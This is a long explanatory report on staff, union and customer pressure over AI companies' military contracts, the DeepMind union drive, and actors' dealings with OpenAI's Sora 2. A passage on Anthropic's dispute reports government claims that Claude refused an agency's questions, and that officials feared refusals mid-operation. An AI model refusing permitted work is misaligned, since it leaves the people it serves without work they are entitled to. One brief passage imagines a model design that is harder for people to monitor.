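In 2018, staff protests led Google to leave a Pentagon drone project and publicly promise not to build AI for weapons. Google removed the promise in February 2025. In April 2026 it agreed to let the US military use its models on classified networks, although about 600 employees had signed a letter against such work. Two months earlier, OpenAI had reworded a similar contract within three days as customers deleted ChatGPT from their phones.

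### Project Maven

Project Maven used AI to analyse drone footage for the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War. Google signed an 18-month contract for the project in September 2017. Diane Greene, who ran Google's cloud business, was trying to break into the government market, which Amazon and Microsoft dominated.

The technology site Gizmodo revealed the contract in March 2018. In an internal petition, employees then asked the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to cancel it and adopt a policy that neither Google nor its contractors would "ever build warfare technology" (Fortune, 2018). Fortune's *Google Won’t Continue Its A.I. Drone Deal With Pentagon After Staff Protests* (2018) reported more than 4,000 signatures and at least a dozen resignations. A source quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Google plans not to renew military deal protested by employees*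 counted over 6,400 signatures. Executives defended the contract by saying that the military was using Google's tools only for non-offensive tasks. On 1 June Greene told staff that Google would let the contract lapse in March 2019 and would not seek a follow-on.

Later that month Google published AI principles in which it pledged not to develop AI for weapons or for surveillance that violated internationally accepted norms.

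Google only partly met the petition's demands. It let the contract expire instead of cancelling it, and its policy was narrower than the one staff had asked for, leaving Google free to sell other services to armed forces. Greene's division was still pursuing a Pentagon cloud contract worth billions.

Without the protest, Google would almost certainly have continued with Project Maven. According to City A.M.'s *Google backtracks over controversial military drone project Maven*, Greene told staff that the company would not choose Maven again because of the backlash. Her strategy depended on government sales, so she had no reason to exaggerate the protesters' influence.

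Even while Google kept its promise, the Pentagon carried on without the company, and only Google's own work changed. The data company Palantir now supplies a targeting system called Maven, and Computer Weekly's *Google AI workers vote to unionise over IDF and US military tech* noted reports that US forces used Maven for targeting in the 2026 war with Iran.

### Project Nimbus and the end of the pledge

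The principles left room to argue about what counted as military work. In 2021 Google and Amazon took on Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion contract to supply cloud computing and AI to Israel's government and military. Google said the project was not meant for sensitive weapons or intelligence work, but some of its staff thought the company could not know this.

Google had tried to calm its protesters in 2018. In 2024 it fired 28 employees who had taken part in protests against Nimbus, according to The National's *Google workers demand union recognition over AI for Israeli military*. TIME reported that nearly 200 people at Google DeepMind, the company's main AI laboratory, signed a letter that year asking it to drop its military contracts, which they said broke Google's own AI rules. A DeepMind employee told The National that management ignored petitions with hundreds of signatures and answered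 questions at staff meetings with lines from the communications team.

The weapons pledge disappeared from Google's public website in February 2025, less than seven years after Google made it. Beatrice Nolan (2026), in *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts*, describes how Google's position gradually shifted over the years after Maven.

### Anthropic's two limits

In July 2025 the Pentagon signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI to develop prototypes for military use. Early in 2026 it wanted to extend this work across its classified networks and insisted that the companies permit "any lawful use" of their models.

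Anthropic's models were already running on classified networks, and the company did not oppose military work, but it refused to drop two exceptions. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, its chief executive, Amodei (2026), objected to mass surveillance of Americans and to fully autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets with no human involved.

He argued that surveillance law had fallen behind the technology. The US government can buy records of people's movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant. Each record may reveal little, but AI can assemble millions of them into a full picture of anybody's life. A promise to obey the law therefore wouldn't prevent mass surveillance. He argued only that today's models are too unreliable for fully autonomous weapons, and he accepted that such weapons might one day be critical to national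 defence.

The Pentagon threatened to drop Anthropic, label it a "supply chain risk", and force it to remove its safeguards under the Defense Production Act, which lets the government direct private industry. On 27 February President Trump announced that the government would stop using Anthropic's products, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced the supply chain label. The formal letter followed on 4 March, allowing the Pentagon to keep Anthropic's products out of its contractors' defence work.

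Pentagon officials argued that national security decisions belong to the department, acting under the law, and not to a private company. They denied any intention to spy on Americans. They also worried that people might die if Anthropic's model, Claude, refused in the middle of an operation. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) describes two incidents that the government cited. In one, Claude would not answer questions from an agency's researchers. In the other, Anthropic complained that a possible operation would break its terms.

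The argument for leaving military decisions to the government is stronger than many campaigners allow. Even Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a critic of the Pentagon's contracts, told The Intercept that private corporations shouldn't make decisions about warfare that properly belong to the state. But the Pentagon wanted suppliers to go beyond obeying existing law and agree in advance to whatever the law might later permit. The executive branch can rewrite much of the relevant policy without Congress.

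Anthropic sued over its designation as a supply chain risk in two courts because the government had relied on two statutes. In August 2026 a federal judge in California found one designation invalid and called it "unlawful retaliation", as Kelley (2026) reported in *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*. In September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. It found that the failed negotiation, not Anthropic's public criticism, had led to the designation, and that a supplier can be a risk without any bad intent. By mid-November Anthropic had asked the full court to rehear the case, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026).

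The Pentagon also applied pressure as a customer, but it wanted fewer limits. If the Washington ruling stands, a developer that accepts campaigners' demands on military use risks losing its business with the Pentagon and some of the Pentagon's contractors.

### OpenAI's contract and the boycott

OpenAI signed its classified agreement on 27 February, hours after the government cut off Anthropic. The night before, Altman had told staff in a memo that he would seek limits on the same two uses. OpenAI gave its reasons the day after signing, in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026). It said that the US military needed strong models, that it wanted to calm the conflict between the government and the industry, and that it had asked the Pentagon to offer every developer the same terms. It also claimed that its contract had more guardrails than any earlier classified agreement, including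 Anthropic's.

A campaign called QuitGPT quickly began urging people to abandon ChatGPT, and its organisers' count of participants soon rose from 1.5 million to 2.5 million. FOX 13 News' *Boycott movement against ChatGPT grows amid OpenAI's Pentagon deal* reports that the larger figure included people who had cancelled a subscription, pledged to stop using the app, or shared news of the boycott on social media, so it could include people who still used ChatGPT. Even if all 2.5 million had left, they would have been less than 0.3 percent of ChatGPT's more than 900 million weekly users.

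Tech Newsday's *QuitGPT* (2026) reports independent data from Sensor Tower, a firm that tracks app use. US users deleted ChatGPT's mobile app 295 percent more often on 28 February than the day before, compared with a typical daily change of 9 percent. New US downloads fell 13 percent that day, while downloads of Claude rose 51 percent. IBTimes UK's *ChatGPT Users Revolt* mistakenly described the 9 percent as the app's average daily churn. An app that lost 9 percent of its users every day would lose nearly all of them within a month.

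The uninstall figures show real anger, but they cover only phones in one country over a few days. They also don't show how many people stopped paying, since users can delete the app without cancelling their subscription, or cancel without deleting it. Neither the organisers nor Sensor Tower counted cancelled subscriptions, so the cost to OpenAI is unknown. ChatGPT still had about 250 million daily mobile users after the spike, according to ContentGrip's *ChatGPT uninstalls spike after OpenAI's defense partnership sparks backlash*. Claude's gains may be partly due to Anthropic's sudden fame.

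Many of those who switched to Claude probably wanted to avoid military AI in general, but switching did little to achieve that. The Wall Street Journal reported in March that US forces had used Anthropic's models in the bombardment of Iran, including to identify targets.

Staff protested at the same time. Almost 500 employees of OpenAI and Google signed a joint letter supporting limits like Anthropic's, according to Townhall, a conservative news site. OpenAI employees also publicly questioned the deal. On Monday 2 March, protesters chalked "Change the contract please" on the pavement outside OpenAI's headquarters, and the company announced new contract wording that day. Google signed its own agreement in April.

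| | Anthropic's demand | OpenAI, 28 February | OpenAI, 2 March | Google, April |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surveillance of Americans | No mass surveillance, even where lawful | No "unconstrained monitoring" of private information, as existing law defines the limits | No intentional surveillance, including through purchased personal data | Technology "not intended for" domestic mass surveillance |
| Autonomous weapons | No fully autonomous weapons for now | No independent control of weapons where law or Pentagon policy requires a human | No change | Technology "should not be used for" them without appropriate human oversight |
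| Safeguards in the model | Keep them for both uses | OpenAI keeps control, by its own account | No change | Google adjusts them at the government's request |

The clause on purchased data was a real improvement. The first version covered only "private information", which arguably left out location and browsing records that anyone can buy, the kind of data Amodei had worried about. OpenAI also announced that intelligence agencies such as the National Security Agency could not use its services without a new agreement.

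Lawyers interviewed for The Atlantic's *OpenAI Is Opening the Door to Government Spying* (2026) thought the new wording seemed to go beyond existing law, but they also found gaps in it. Words such as "intentionally" and "deliberate" could allow surveillance that the government calls incidental, and much purchased data might not count as "personal or identifiable". Brad Carson, a former general counsel of the Army, dismissed the additions as "vaporous things that seem good".

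OpenAI made no concession on weapons. Its contract cites a Pentagon directive that sets out how the military must test and approve autonomous weapons but does not ban them. OpenAI replied that its models run only in the cloud, whereas a fully autonomous weapon would need a model on board. That is a reasonable answer about drones, but a weaker one about a model in a data centre that suggests hundreds of targets to officers who have little time to check them.

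OpenAI almost certainly would not have added the surveillance clause that week without the backlash. On 28 February it said it was confident that its contract ruled out mass surveillance, which suggests it was not already planning a stronger clause. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), Altman approached the Pentagon to rework the deal. He told staff that the rush to announce it had "looked opportunistic and sloppy".

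It is harder to judge which group deserves the credit for the change. Staff, customers, lawyers and reporters all objected over the same weekend, and Anthropic's refusal had given them a standard to hold OpenAI to. The Decoder attributed the change to both employees and departing users. The boycott made the critics harder to ignore, but the lawyers and researchers had identified the missing clause. Noam Brown, an OpenAI researcher, acknowledged that the original wording had left "legitimate questions unanswered" about lawful surveillance.

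Outsiders cannot fully check whether the change lasted. OpenAI announced the clause before the two sides had formally signed it. In September The Intercept published documents it had obtained by suing the Pentagon under freedom of information law. One, an update to OpenAI's earlier prototype contract, described models with "minimal refusal rates", meaning they would seldom turn down a military request. The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026) recounts that a government lawyer confirmed this was the signed version, then withdrew the confirmation. OpenAI said it had rejected the phrase and that the Pentagon had released a draft. The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026) reports that the government had blacked out the whole section on oversight of the system in the classified agreement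 of 27 February. OpenAI maintains that its signed agreement contains the limits it announced.

### Google's agreement

In April 2026, before Google signed its military deal, about 600 employees, including more than 20 directors and vice presidents, asked management to reject all classified work. They argued that this was the only way to ensure Google would not be associated with serious harm. In *Why I Left Google DeepMind*, Alex Turner, a safety researcher, describes lobbying against the deal from inside the company, including over lunch with Jeff Dean, one of Google's most senior scientists, who had signed a legal brief in support of Anthropic. Turner wrote that senior management had insisted Google would not give in.

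Google signed late that month, and on 1 May the Pentagon named it among eight companies with agreements for classified networks. The contract permits "any lawful government purpose" and gives Google no right to veto a use. Charlie Bullock, a lawyer at the Institute for Law & AI, told Fortune that Google's terms lacked even the contractual guarantee on surveillance that OpenAI's seemed to contain, and that Google must remove technical safeguards that interfere with the government's use. OpenAI's concession had not become the industry standard eight weeks after it was made.

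In an internal memo, Google told staff that it "proudly" works with the US military and would continue to do so. It later added that it reviews every public-sector contract against its AI principles and acceptable use policies, and that employees have protected channels to raise concerns. It could also point out that its rivals had accepted similar terms and that refusing carried legal and business risks.

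By May the letter had about a thousand signatures, but Google did not change course. Turner left in June, and two more DeepMind researchers, Andreas Kirsch and Sofia Liguori, resigned in October. *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (Biddle, 2026) describes how Liguori had stopped work the day after Google announced the agreement and used up sick leave and holiday in a one-person protest. Hirschman's warning about exit applies here, because each resignation brought press coverage but also removed a critic from the company.

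### Why the 2018 promise did not last

Google's pledge was a voluntary policy, and the employees who had won it had no agreed right to be consulted about changes, so Google could delete it on its own. The pledge depended on the pressure that had produced it, which Google spent the following years reducing.

Laura Nolan, an engineer who resigned over Maven, told Fortune that Google learned from the episode to restrict internal communication. It closed many mailing lists and its internal social network, where staff could have organised. Layoffs across the industry also made employers less worried by threats to quit, and some executives hope that AI will replace engineers. Elite AI researchers are still scarce, but most of the thousands who signed in 2018 weren't among them. One DeepMind researcher told Fortune that many colleagues hadn't heard about the 2026 agreement because Google never clearly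 announced it to them.

Companies prefer to cite competition, but that explanation is only partly convincing, since Google also had rivals for Pentagon work in 2018 and still gave up Maven. By 2026, the consequences of refusing were more serious. A company that refused in 2018 lost a contract, whereas Anthropic was fighting in court to stay in the defence market at all. A refusal by Google would also have been unlikely to keep AI off the classified networks, because OpenAI and xAI had already signed up.

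A promise shared by all the large developers might have been harder to abandon, and the joint letter from OpenAI and Google staff was a step towards one. Some DeepMind employees in London instead voted that spring to seek union recognition, and their demands included the return of the weapons pledge.

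## The union drive at Google DeepMind

Google employees who protested in 2018 won a promise from the company but no right to negotiate over it. In 2026 some staff at Google DeepMind in London sought that right through union recognition, hoping to become the first workforce at a frontier developer to unionise. As of 1 December they expected a ballot of about 1,200 people. Winning would oblige Google to bargain over pay, hours and holidays, but not over weapons, the issue that started the campaign.

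### From a members' vote to a staff ballot

A British union that an employer refuses to recognise can apply to the Central Arbitration Committee (CAC), an independent tribunal. Unite and the Communication Workers Union (CWU) had already applied for recognition at Google UK. The CAC published the result in *CAC Outcome* (2025) in November 2025, and Google still had no recognised union in Britain the following spring.

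The unions at DeepMind had a new grievance to organise around, the company's military contracts. Sofia Liguori, the engineer who resigned in October 2026, had met the organisers through a colleague who was leaving for ethical reasons. HR NEWS's *The DeepMind Engineer Who Quit Over Gaza* reports that she stayed another year to work on the campaign and helped organise a demonstration outside the office in February 2026.

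In early May the CWU's members at DeepMind voted by 98 percent to seek recognition. The union announced the percentage but not the number of votes, which could have been 50 or 500. DeepMind's general employees had not voted, as Fortune (2026) reported and the company said in its first response. Semafor's *UK Google DeepMind staff vote to unionize* (2026) treated the vote as a decision by the whole UK staff.

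The unions then wrote to Google asking it to recognise them jointly for bargaining on pay, hours and holidays. They also publicly demanded that Google stop letting Israel and the US military use its AI, restore its promise not to build weapons or surveillance tools, create an independent ethics body, and let individual employees refuse projects on moral grounds.

Google rejected the request on 19 May but offered to meet through Acas, the state-backed conciliation service. A spokeswoman called this "a standard next step" and said the company valued direct dialogue with its employees, according to LBC's *Google agrees to talks with UK DeepMind staff over calls to unionise*. The Communication Workers Union presented the offer as a historic first in *Google AI Workers to Enter Union Recognition Talks* (2026). The offer was also a way to delay the legal process. According to Reuters, it opened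 a window of 20 working days, extendable by agreement, before the unions could go to the CAC.

The talks did not lead to recognition, which the CWU was still seeking in November. On 1 December Steinhorn (2026), in *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage*, wrote that staff would vote soon. She gives no date and does not say whether the CAC ordered the ballot or the two sides agreed to it. Either is possible. As an example of an agreed vote, managers and a union at the games company Rockstar settled on a recognition ballot that November after four months of talks.

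Under its official timetable, the CAC has 10 working days to accept or reject an application, then up to 30 to settle which staff the bargaining unit covers if the parties disagree. After it announces a ballot, the unions have 10 working days to call it off, and the vote must take place within 20 working days after the committee appoints someone to run it. These limits add up to 70 working days, or about 14 weeks, and the committee can extend most of them. If the unions applied in November and Google contested the unit, the vote might not take place until March 2027.

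### The arithmetic of recognition

Britain changed its union recognition rules on 6 April 2026, a month before the unions wrote to Google. Previously, they would have had to show that most of the bargaining unit was likely to support them, which is why Unite the Union's *Petition in Support of Union Recognition at Google UK* asked staff for signatures. They would also have had to win the votes of 40 percent of everyone in the unit. *New changes due to the Employment Rights Act 2025* (2026), an official notice, confirms that the government has abolished both requirements.

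The CAC's guide for applications received from 30 October 2026, *Statutory Recognition*, sets out the remaining tests. The committee can accept an application only if at least 10 percent of the unit belong to the unions. If more than half belong, it normally declares the unions recognised without a ballot. It must still hold one in some cases, for example if it has credible evidence that many union members don't want the union to bargain for them. If half or fewer belong, staff vote. In any ballot, the unions need a majority of the votes cast to win recognition.

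| | Unit of 1,000 | Unit of 1,200 |
|---|---|---|
| Union members needed to apply | 100 | 120 |
| Members normally needed to win without a ballot | 501 | 601 |
| Yes votes needed if half the staff vote | 251 | 301 |
| Yes votes needed if 80 percent vote | 401 | 481 |
| Minimum yes votes under the abolished rule | 400 | 480 |

The reform helps the unions only if turnout is below 80 percent, because above that a bare majority would have satisfied the old rule. At 50 percent turnout, the old rule would have required four-fifths of voters to say yes. Steinhorn's sources hope that more than half the office will vote, so the change could decide the result.

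If Google and the unions disagree about the size of the bargaining unit, the CAC must first consider whether the unions' proposal is compatible with effective management. Google could argue that DeepMind's London staff belong in a single unit with its other 7,000 or so UK employees, in which case the unions would need more than 800 members to continue. Nobody has reported that Google has made this argument.

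If the unions lost, the CAC could not accept another application from them for substantially the same unit for three years. The same bar applies if they withdraw after the committee has accepted their application, so they have good reason to count their supporters carefully first.

Once the Central Arbitration Committee accepts an application, neither side may try to influence the result with threats, dismissals or payments for votes. If Google broke this rule and then disobeyed an order to remedy the breach, the committee could declare the unions recognised without a vote.

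### What Google would have to discuss

Statutory recognition covers pay, hours and holidays, and the employer must also consult the recognised union about training where the CAC has imposed the bargaining procedure. According to Steinhorn, DeepMind now argues that staff cannot use recognition to bargain over which contracts and technologies they work on. This is basically right as a description of the statutory scheme. LBC also understood that recognition did not cover business strategy or corporate governance.

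But an employer may agree to bargain over more. *Trade Union Recognition* (2026), a guide by the law firm Lewis Silkin, lists the subjects a collective agreement can cover, including terms of employment, discipline, and the allocation of work or duties. The right to refuse a project fits this list fairly easily, since Google could write it as a rule that managers must offer objectors other work and may not punish them for asking. The ethics body fits badly because it concerns how the company governs itself, and the weapons pledge hardly fits at all because it is a decision about what to sell and to whom.

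The three demands would also differ in how long they lasted. Lewis Silkin notes that most collective agreements bind the parties "in honour only", so a union usually cannot sue an employer for breaking one. However, terms about an individual's job can become part of her own contract, which she can enforce. A right to refuse work could therefore survive a change of management, unlike the 2018 pledge. It would not stop a project, though, because Google could give the work to somebody else.

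Recognition might still help the campaign indirectly. If the CAC had to impose a bargaining procedure, a court could order Google to follow it, but could not make it agree to anything. The unions would meet management regularly, and could offer to limit their pay demands in return for a refusal right. They could also ask for information they needed for bargaining, which matters in a closed company. That information would cover pay and conditions, not the Pentagon contract.

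The unions could also call a strike, with or without recognition. They would first have to ballot their members, and British law would protect them from being sued only if the dispute was mainly about employment matters. A strike for a right to refuse military work might be protected, but one to make Google cancel the contract probably would not be.

Some DeepMind staff have considered a research strike, in which they would stop doing work likely to improve core products such as Gemini, Google's main family of AI models. This would be less visible than a walkout, since Gemini would keep working. The damage would come months later, in a weaker next model, which an employer worried about its rivals might take more seriously than a one-day walkout. But it would be hard to tell who was taking part, or whether the strike was the reason for slow progress in research. Google could also withhold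 pay from people who did only part of their jobs. No research strike had taken place at DeepMind by the start of December. After resigning, Liguori said that petitions had not been enough and that staff should have gone on strike that year.

### The agreement with Prospect

In November Google made a deal with a different union, Prospect. UA.News' *Google grants Prospect access to 7,000 UK employees*, which relays a Guardian report, says Prospect may hold meetings in Google's offices, including its King's Cross headquarters, and contact staff who are not members. The agreement covers about 7,000 people, including YouTube employees but not DeepMind staff, for whom Google was expected to make a separate arrangement.

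Parliament deserves most of the credit for Prospect's access agreement with Google, which *Prospect union secures access agreement with Google in latest big tech win* (Kelly, 2026) describes as a victory for the union. A new right for unions to request access to workplaces had come into force on 30 October, days before the announcement, and Google said it had signed to comply with the law. The Legal 500's *A Trade Union Wants Access To Your Workforce* (2026) explains that a union needs no existing members in the workplace to request access, that the employer has 15 working days to respond, and that penalties for non-compliance can reach £500,000. Meta, also subject to the law, had made a similar agreement with Prospect.

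A right of access lets a union recruit, but it doesn't oblige Google to negotiate, and the union cannot use it to organise industrial action. It could help the CWU before a ballot, when the union has to reach the hundreds of DeepMind staff who haven't joined.

### Acting together under American law

In the United States, the National Labor Relations Act of 1935 protects employees who organise without a recognised union. It covers "concerted activities" for "mutual aid or protection", and even two colleagues complaining together about their conditions can qualify. In 1962 the Supreme Court applied the act to seven machinists at Washington Aluminum who had no union and had walked out of a freezing workshop.

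The complaint must concern the workers' interests as employees. In *Eastex v. NLRB* (1978) the Supreme Court read this requirement broadly, protecting workers who handed out a newsletter that criticised a presidential veto of a higher minimum wage, but it also said that some causes are too remote from the job to qualify.

Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, argued in November 2026 that many safety issues at AI companies are also workplace issues. His examples include whistleblower protection, audit requirements, safety team staffing, and the risk that self-improving AI will take over researchers' jobs.

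Some of these are stronger than others. Rules on whistleblowing determine whether an employee can be punished for speaking, and staffing determines how much work each person has to do, so both are close to ordinary labour disputes. Job losses from automation are also close, but the law more clearly protects a demand for notice, retraining or severance pay than a demand that the company stop the research. An outside audit of a model's dangers is a condition of employment only if it changes what staff do or whom they may talk to. Scott Alexander concedes that a danger to the whole world probably wouldn't count, since courts would ask whether it harmed working conditions more than everything else.

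The act also excludes supervisors and managers, which may include senior researchers who direct teams. These researchers are often the people whose departure would hurt the company most.

Research strikes have another legal problem in America. The law protects employees who stop all work over their conditions, but generally not those who stay at work, draw their salaries and refuse selected tasks. A group that wanted legal protection would have to walk out completely, and would lose the quietness that makes a research strike attractive.

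The Alphabet Workers Union, which has more than 1,000 members at Google's parent company, is an example of staff organizing without bargaining rights. In November 2026 Google announced that schools which turned off its Gemini tools would lose access to its search engine from the following year. Hundreds of employees signed the union's petition against this, according to Mother Jones' *Google workers tell their employer not to punish schools that don't want AI* (2026). They argued that the policy would drive schools away from Google altogether. Managers acknowledged the petition but did not respond to its specific demands. The act may not protect petitions about how the company treats customers, so employees who sign them take a risk.

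### Scarcity as bargaining power

Scott Alexander thinks these legal limits matter less for AI researchers than for other workers. He argues that Starbucks staff need the law's protection because the company could easily replace them, whereas leading AI researchers are worth tens of millions of dollars each and hardly anybody else can do their work. If a dozen of them threatened to leave together, the company would want to negotiate even if the law didn't require it. He suggests that any two employees could start by calling themselves a safety union or, if that sounded too hostile, a research council. DeepMind's staff have sought formal recognition, but he does not expect such groups to do so.

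He also describes the Coalition of Concerned AI Staff, a group that supports employees who want to organise and is looking into other ways to help them. It is not a union that bargains with an employer. He vouches for its organisers, but gives no names or membership figures and mentions no demand the group has made of a company. The group is an attempt to build the kind of organisation he recommends, but it does not yet show that such an organisation works.

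The events at DeepMind support part of his argument. Employees told Steinhorn that management had been "timid" in opposing the union, that the company worried about losing staff, and that it had not laid anyone off for years. Liguori also published her employment contract, which contained a lifelong non-disparagement clause. Steinhorn, whose sources are on the union's side, reports that the company is now looking to amend such clauses in existing contracts. If it does, it will be conceding to one well-informed person with a document, much as OpenAI did in 2024, and not to a strike threat.

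The scarcity of AI researchers has so far achieved nothing on the military contracts. About 600 Google employees, some of them very senior, had signed the letter against classified work when the company went ahead with it. They had not threatened to stop working, though, so this wasn't a decisive test. OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers in October points to a separate risk. Scott Alexander plausibly says companies would be reluctant to fire dozens of researchers at once, but any organisation begins with two or three people, and a company can manage without them.

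Because their skills are scarce, researchers can also solve their own problems by moving to a rival, which is easier than organising their colleagues. Hirschman's warning about exit therefore applies to them more than to most workers.

Highly paid staff can afford a long strike, but many hold equity whose value depends on their employer's success. This conflict of interest is probably greater at OpenAI or Anthropic than at DeepMind, whose parent company has many other businesses. Steinhorn traces the weakness of unions in technology partly to stock options, and cites official figures of 3.7 percent union membership among Americans in computer and mathematical jobs, compared with 10 percent in other industries.

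Staff also disagree with each other. In November, Rockstar's UK employees voted against union recognition by 75.3 percent to 24.7, on a turnout of 93.2 percent, according to Inquisitr's *Rockstar Games' U.K. staff vote 75.3% against union recognition* (2026). After more than a year of campaigning, fewer than a quarter of the workforce had voted for the union. Rockstar is an imperfect comparison, since the vote there was largely about pay and conditions, and the company had dismissed 31 union members the year before. Still, the result is a good reason not to read much into a 98 percent vote among people who had already joined.

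The divisions between companies may be deeper. One DeepMind employee told Steinhorn that American colleagues worry more about AI threatening human existence than about contracts with defence departments, and that Anthropic's staff place unusual trust in its leaders, though some there are interested in organising. Scott Alexander argues that even people who trust their employer have a reason to organise. An executive who promises to put safety first has trouble convincing anybody, because no one inside the company can hold him to it. A staff organisation ready to protest if he broke his word would make the promise more credible. But it would have to be willing to protest against a leader its members admired, and know enough about the company's decisions to notice the breach.

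### Agreements between unions

The most ambitious part of Scott Alexander's proposal would let staff at rival companies refuse the same risky work together. A developer often defends a risky decision by saying that a rival will do the same thing first, and antitrust law makes it hard for the companies to agree to hold back. Unions face less antitrust scrutiny. He imagines OpenAI ordering its researchers to build a "looped transformer", a model design that would be harder for people to monitor. The staff object, and Altman replies that Anthropic will build one if they don't. The staff then ask the employees' organisation at Anthropic whether it would strike to prevent that. If it would, both groups can refuse, and neither company has to worry that the other will build one.

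He admits that Meta and DeepSeek could still build the model. But he hopes that a deal between staff at two companies would give the rest of the industry, or a government, something to copy.

American antitrust law is an obstacle to this plan. Unions are exempt from it when they act on their own in their members' interests, but they can lose the exemption by combining with employers. In *Allen Bradley v. IBEW* (1945) the Supreme Court ruled against an electricians' union that had joined with New York manufacturers and contractors to keep out other firms' goods. In *United Mine Workers v. Pennington* (1965) it held that a union could not conspire with one group of employers to impose terms on their competitors. If Altman quietly encouraged his staff to make the deal because he wanted Anthropic to stop too, the deal would start to resemble those cases. Scott Alexander acknowledges the risk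 of a "nod-and-wink deal", and thinks that even without one, the plan borders on illegality if the demand is unrelated to working conditions.

Two parts of his advice also conflict. He prefers informal groups because they are quick to set up and free to campaign on any subject. But he notes that legally recognised unions get more exemptions from antitrust law and face closer scrutiny to make sure they stick to workplace conditions. A group that is free to demand a halt to a model design therefore has less antitrust protection when it negotiates across companies. He replies that human-level AI could arrive before a court case ends, and that the case would bring good publicity in the meantime. That may persuade a campaigner but not a researcher who could be named in the lawsuit.

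The plan would be hard to extend to London. British law doesn't protect sympathy strikes, so DeepMind's staff could not lawfully stop work just to support workers at OpenAI. They would need a dispute with Google over their own terms of employment.

Scott Alexander urges researchers to act soon because AI could start to make them obsolete as early as 2027, and DeepMind's organisers give a similar reason for unionising now. If they are right, the three-year bar on a new application is a much heavier penalty than it would be in another industry, because their members might be easier to replace by the time the unions could apply again.

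## Performers' unions and data workers' unions

The engineers at Google DeepMind want to bargain with their own employer. Film actors do not work for OpenAI, and the people who label data and moderate content for AI companies mostly work for contractors. Both groups have organised anyway, with very different results. In October 2025 the American actors' union, SAG-AFTRA, obtained an expression of regret and stricter filters from OpenAI within three weeks of a product launch. Facebook moderators in Kenya first sued Meta in 2022, and by October 2026 no court had decided whether their claims were true.

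### The actors' union and Sora 2

OpenAI released Sora 2, a model that turns written descriptions into realistic video with sound, on 30 September 2025, together with an invitation-only app. Real people had to opt in to appear in videos. According to OpenAI's *Launching Sora responsibly* (2025), users could add their own face and voice, decide who could put them in videos, and withdraw permission at any time. OpenAI also tried to block videos of public figures who had not signed up. Users could make videos of fictional characters such as SpongeBob unless the copyright holder opted out.

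The early complaints about OpenAI's Sora 2 were mostly about copyrighted characters. TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA's Sean Astin Condemns Sora 2's 'Opt-Out' Copyright Model* describes an open letter from the Motion Picture Association, which represents the big studios, and an attack from the talent agency CAA two days later. On 9 October, SAG-AFTRA's leaders told members that "Opt-out isn't consent", but gave OpenAI some credit for how it handled faces and voices.

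But the filters for faces and voices sometimes failed. TheWrap's *OpenAI Works With SAG-AFTRA, Agencies on Sora 2 Guardrails* reports that Bryan Cranston, the star of *Breaking Bad*, told the union that people were generating videos of him without his permission. On 20 October, Cranston, the union, OpenAI, two talent agencies and the agents' trade association issued a joint statement, reprinted in Geek Therapy's *SAG-AFTRA, OpenAI, Bryan Cranston Collaborate to Ensure Voice and Likeness Protections* (2025). OpenAI expressed regret for the "unintentional generations", said it had strengthened its guardrails, and promised to respond quickly to complaints.

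The signatories, including the union, agreed that OpenAI had had the opt-in rule from the start, although MPR News' *Hollywood pushes OpenAI for consent* (2025) presented it as new. So the union won better enforcement of an existing rule, and Tom's Guide noted that OpenAI had not explained what it was changing. OpenAI would probably have repaired the filter eventually, because videos of a famous actor obviously breached its own policy. It seems less likely that it would have apologised publicly or made a promise about complaints without the union.

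OpenAI also made concessions on characters, but the union can claim little credit for them. Altman had promised copyright holders more "granular control" on 3 October, before the studios' open letter and the union's memo. eWeek's *OpenAI Is Going To Let Copyright Holders Opt Out of Sora 2* reports that he wanted a system similar to the one for real people. By 20 October OpenAI was promising to block well-known characters from its public feed. Altman said he had been hearing from rights holders, so the studios may have pressed him privately before they did so publicly.

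### Why OpenAI listened to actors

SAG-AFTRA could not strike against OpenAI, which did not employ its members as performers. The union had the advantage that Bryan Cranston is famous, and anyone could understand the complaint by watching a fake video of him, without a whistleblower to explain it.

The law also helped, though less than some reports implied. Many American states give people a right to control the commercial use of their name and face. According to SAG-AFTRA, Governor Newsom signed two more California laws, on digital replicas of performers, at the union's Los Angeles headquarters in September 2024. One of them mainly regulates contracts between performers and the people who hire them, so it did little to stop strangers from typing Cranston's name into an app.

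The union's allies probably mattered most. The agencies represent the stars, and the studios own the characters and can afford long copyright cases. OpenAI also wanted to do business with them, since Altman was already planning to share revenue with rights holders.

This alliance had limits. Disney soon agreed to license hundreds of its characters to Sora for three years, and SAG-AFTRA, in a statement quoted by Gizmodo, again insisted on performers' informed consent. A studio can be satisfied with payment for the rights to a cartoon character, but an actor may not want to sell the use of their face at all.

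People without agents had less protection. The opt-in rule did not cover the dead, and users made videos of Martin Luther King Jr. and Robin Williams. OpenAI agreed to remove videos of King after his estate complained. By March 2026, according to OpenAI's *Creating with Sora safely* (2026), users could upload photographs of other people and animate them if they declared that those people had consented. OpenAI promised especially strict filters for these videos and kept its block on public figures, but ordinary people's protection now depended partly on uploaders telling the truth.

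The next day, 24 March, OpenAI announced that it would close Sora. Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* (2026) attributed the decision to a shortage of computing power and a narrower focus, and nothing suggests that the actors caused it. OpenAI's *What to know about the Sora discontinuation* gives 26 April as the app's last day and 24 September as the planned end of access for software developers. Field's *OpenAI shuts down Sora video generator* (2026) reported that the company also wound down a $1 billion deal with Disney. Because the October promises applied to Sora, nobody can now test whether OpenAI would have kept them.

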